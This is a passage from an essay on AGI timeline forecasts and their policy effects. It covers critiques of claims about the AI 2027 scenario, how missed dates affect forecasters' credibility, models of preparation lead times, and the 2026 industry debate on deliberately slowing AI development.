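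The revised forecast doesn't support that last claim. In March 2026 Kokotajlo still gave AGI a 28% chance of arriving within the current presidential term. Marcus could reasonably reject that estimate, but not while citing Kokotajlo's change of mind as confirmation. The order of events also counts against blaming *AI 2027* for American policy. Trump revoked the Biden administration's safety testing order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, before the scenario appeared that April. Marcus's argument is stronger if he means the general belief that AGI was near, which was older than the scenario.

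According to Marcus, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan noticed the revision and was angry at having been misled. But Krishnan had already dismissed imminent AGI as a harmful distraction that was "effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and crypto, declared in August 2025, months before the new dates, that "Doomer narratives were wrong", but he was making a different point. In the post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces, he argued that no model had improved itself and left the rest behind, since the leading models were still overtaking one another. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) notes that he also said this could change.

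For both advisers, then, the revision could only confirm an existing view. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the administration changed its approach in 2026 because Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that officials came to see it as a national security threat. The White House then opposed the company's plan to extend access from roughly 50 companies to 120. The model's demonstrated ability affected these officials more than any forecast of shorter or longer timelines.

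The forecast dates have since moved earlier. By November 2026, the AI Futures Project expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. A government that had relaxed in January because of the revision would have lost its reason for doing so about ten months later, when the same forecasters changed their estimate.

### What a missed date costs

Forecasters who publish an early date risk being ignored later if the date passes without the predicted event. There is good evidence that journalists and opponents remember such misses. When Amodei predicted in January 2026 that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years, Fortune (2026) noted that he had not always been right about AI's effects, though it credited him with a largely accurate record on AI's capabilities. Critics pronounced *AI 2027* dead more than a year before the end of 2027.

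There is much less evidence that people stop listening to warnings after earlier forecasts prove wrong. According to The Decoder, the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause had no effect on the industry's pace. Yet in October 2025, former US national security adviser Susan Rice and computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton signed the same institute's call for a ban on developing superintelligence. The comparison is loose because the 2023 letter failed as an appeal, not as a forecast. The AI Futures Project also found an audience for its next essay, in July 2026. Nobody has documented an official declining to act on a warning because an earlier date had been wrong.

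When a forecast fails, the forecaster should lose more trust the more confident she was. Suppose an official thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be well calibrated, so that events happen as often as she says, or an alarmist, whose predicted events have a 10% chance whatever probability she gives. She gives a 90% chance of AGI by a certain year, and the year passes without it. A calibrated forecaster would miss like this one time in ten and an alarmist nine times in ten, so the official's confidence that she is well calibrated should fall from 50% to 10%. If she had said 20%, it should fall only to 47%. Publishing a low probability with the date therefore protects most of a forecaster's credibility, provided that newspapers print both, which many did not do when they covered *AI 2027*.

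A cautious date carries the opposite risk, that people prepare too late, but neither the European nor the American case illustrates this well. Von der Leyen's speech implied that officials who expected human-like AI around 2050 had written a budget that couldn't respond to it. But she blamed the same rigid budget for the EU's difficulties with floods and the war in Ukraine, so the AI forecast can't have been the main cause. The American administration had no testing requirement when Mythos appeared because it had chosen to abolish one for the sake of American leadership in AI.

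Forecasting an early date for AGI can also distort preparation. A Lawfare critique of the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who forecast AGI by 2027, warns that if people believe superintelligence is three years away, security agencies can justify almost anything, including nationalising laboratories and restricting foreign researchers. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of a race to AGI gives governments an excuse to neglect the harm existing AI does. Both arguments are plausible, but like the case against cautious dates, they rest on few examples.

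### Learning that AI will come later, and making it come later

A forecaster's median can move from 2033 to 2034 because she has learned something about the world or because a government has slowed AI development by a year. The two shifts differ in value, since only the slowdown changes the pace of development itself.

Suppose a woman is running for a train that leaves in ten minutes. If she hears that it leaves in eleven, she will keep running, so the news has no practical value to her because it doesn't change her decision. But the extra minute may be the reason she catches the train. More time can be valuable even if everyone carries on exactly as before.

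The lognormal model with *s* = 1 can put numbers on this. If a deliberate slowdown moves every possible arrival date back by one year, a measure with a lead time of *L* years is ready with probability P(*T* > *L* − 1) instead of P(*T* > *L*):

| Median before the slowdown | Ready in 18 months: no slowdown / one year | Ready in 5 years: no slowdown / one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 34% / 76% | 5% / 8% |
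| 2030 | 84% / 98% | 41% / 50% |
| 2033 | 94% / over 99% | 63% / 71% |
| 2060 | Over 99% / over 99% | 97% / 98% |

With a median forecast of 2033, a testing office that takes five years to set up is worth starting if its benefit is at least 1.6 times its cost. If the median is a year later, the threshold falls to 1.4. Few proposals fall between the two thresholds, so learning of the later date would rarely change whether a government builds the office. But the extra year raises the expected benefit of every such office by about 13%.

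An extra year to prepare helps most when advanced AI is close and a policy measure can be put in place quickly. If the median forecast is 2027, the extra year more than doubles the chance that a measure needing 18 months will be ready in time, but a measure needing five years still has almost no chance. For someone whose median forecast is 2060, a one-year slowdown in the 2020s makes almost no difference.

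The calculation assumes that people use the time. Let Δ*r* be the fall in the chance of catastrophe thanks to the work done in the extra year, *V* the value of a future without catastrophe, and *B* the benefits that society loses by having advanced AI a year later. The slowdown is worthwhile if

Δr × V > B

If a one-year slowdown for testing and safety research lowers the risk by two percentage points, it is worthwhile as long as the future is worth more than 50 years of AI's benefits. If it lowers the risk by half a point, the future has to be worth more than 200 years of those benefits. If the laboratories keep working as before and the government does nothing, the slowdown loses a year of benefits without lowering the risk.

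Some people will reject this way of counting. A patient who dies in the extra year of delay, waiting for a treatment that AI would have found, gains nothing from a safer future. People who care mainly about those alive today should therefore accept a much shorter delay than people who give great weight to later generations, even if both groups agree about the risk.

A successful slowdown makes the original warning look wrong. If a forecaster predicts AGI in 2028, governments respond by slowing development, and AGI arrives in 2030, her forecast looks two years off. Lifland and colleagues avoid part of this problem by stating that their dates assume no deliberate slowdown, but headlines are unlikely to include that condition.

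### The 2026 debate on pacing

Several people in the AI industry asked for more time in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He wrote that in four years AI had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If institutions can't move much faster, slowing AI is the other way to narrow the gap between them.

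In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, about a decade later than the group expected it. The plan, as Axios describes it, would slow research, make laboratories more open about their work, and spread power across more companies and countries. A delay that long would leave time for a treaty with inspectors.

Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. This modest request makes sense because a slowdown also takes time to prepare. If governments need three years to agree on how to check one another's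 laboratories, they can't wait until 2028 to start preparing for a slowdown that year.

Amodei went further in September, asking in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for a slowdown to gain "an extra year or two". The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A year or two is roughly what Illinois needed between signing its AI safety law and the first audits.

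The usual objection to slowing down is that competitors would pull ahead. In January Sacks had warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, and Fortune (2026) reported that he equated calls for more safety infrastructure with wilfully abandoning the race. The objection is strong when a company or country slows down alone, because the next developer will overtake it if it pauses for longer than its lead. If it is three months ahead, pausing for a year puts a rival nine months ahead, and the rival may be less careful. Sacks also observed that the leading models perform about equally well, which suggests that these leads are short.

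An agreement among all the main developers to slow down would answer the objection if they could check that everyone was complying. Without such checks, the first developer to break the agreement would gain an advantage. In an interview for Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast, Kokotajlo described a scenario in which the United States and China make their AI research so transparent to each other that neither feels forced to race.

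Some people will also distrust Amodei because of his commercial interests. The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen regarded his forecasts as marketing. He also heads one of the leading AI companies, so he might be glad to see a slowdown hold back its rivals. But a slowdown would cost Anthropic revenue too, so his interest in asking for one is less clear than his interest in predicting that his product will soon be extraordinarily powerful.

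"Pacing the Frontier" addressed its request to the US government, and the most immediate obstacle was President Trump. In late September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI, as CBS News and the Associated Press reported. Without the government's support, companies can let in evaluators and delay their own releases, but they can't force a competitor to do the same.

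Two months after Amodei asked for an extra year or two, METR found that his company was developing AI at very roughly twice its earlier pace. This is what we would expect, if the competitor objection is right, from a company that wants a slowdown but won't slow down alone. The faster pace also means that delay sacrifices more progress, because a laboratory that delays by one year now gives up two years of progress at the old rate.
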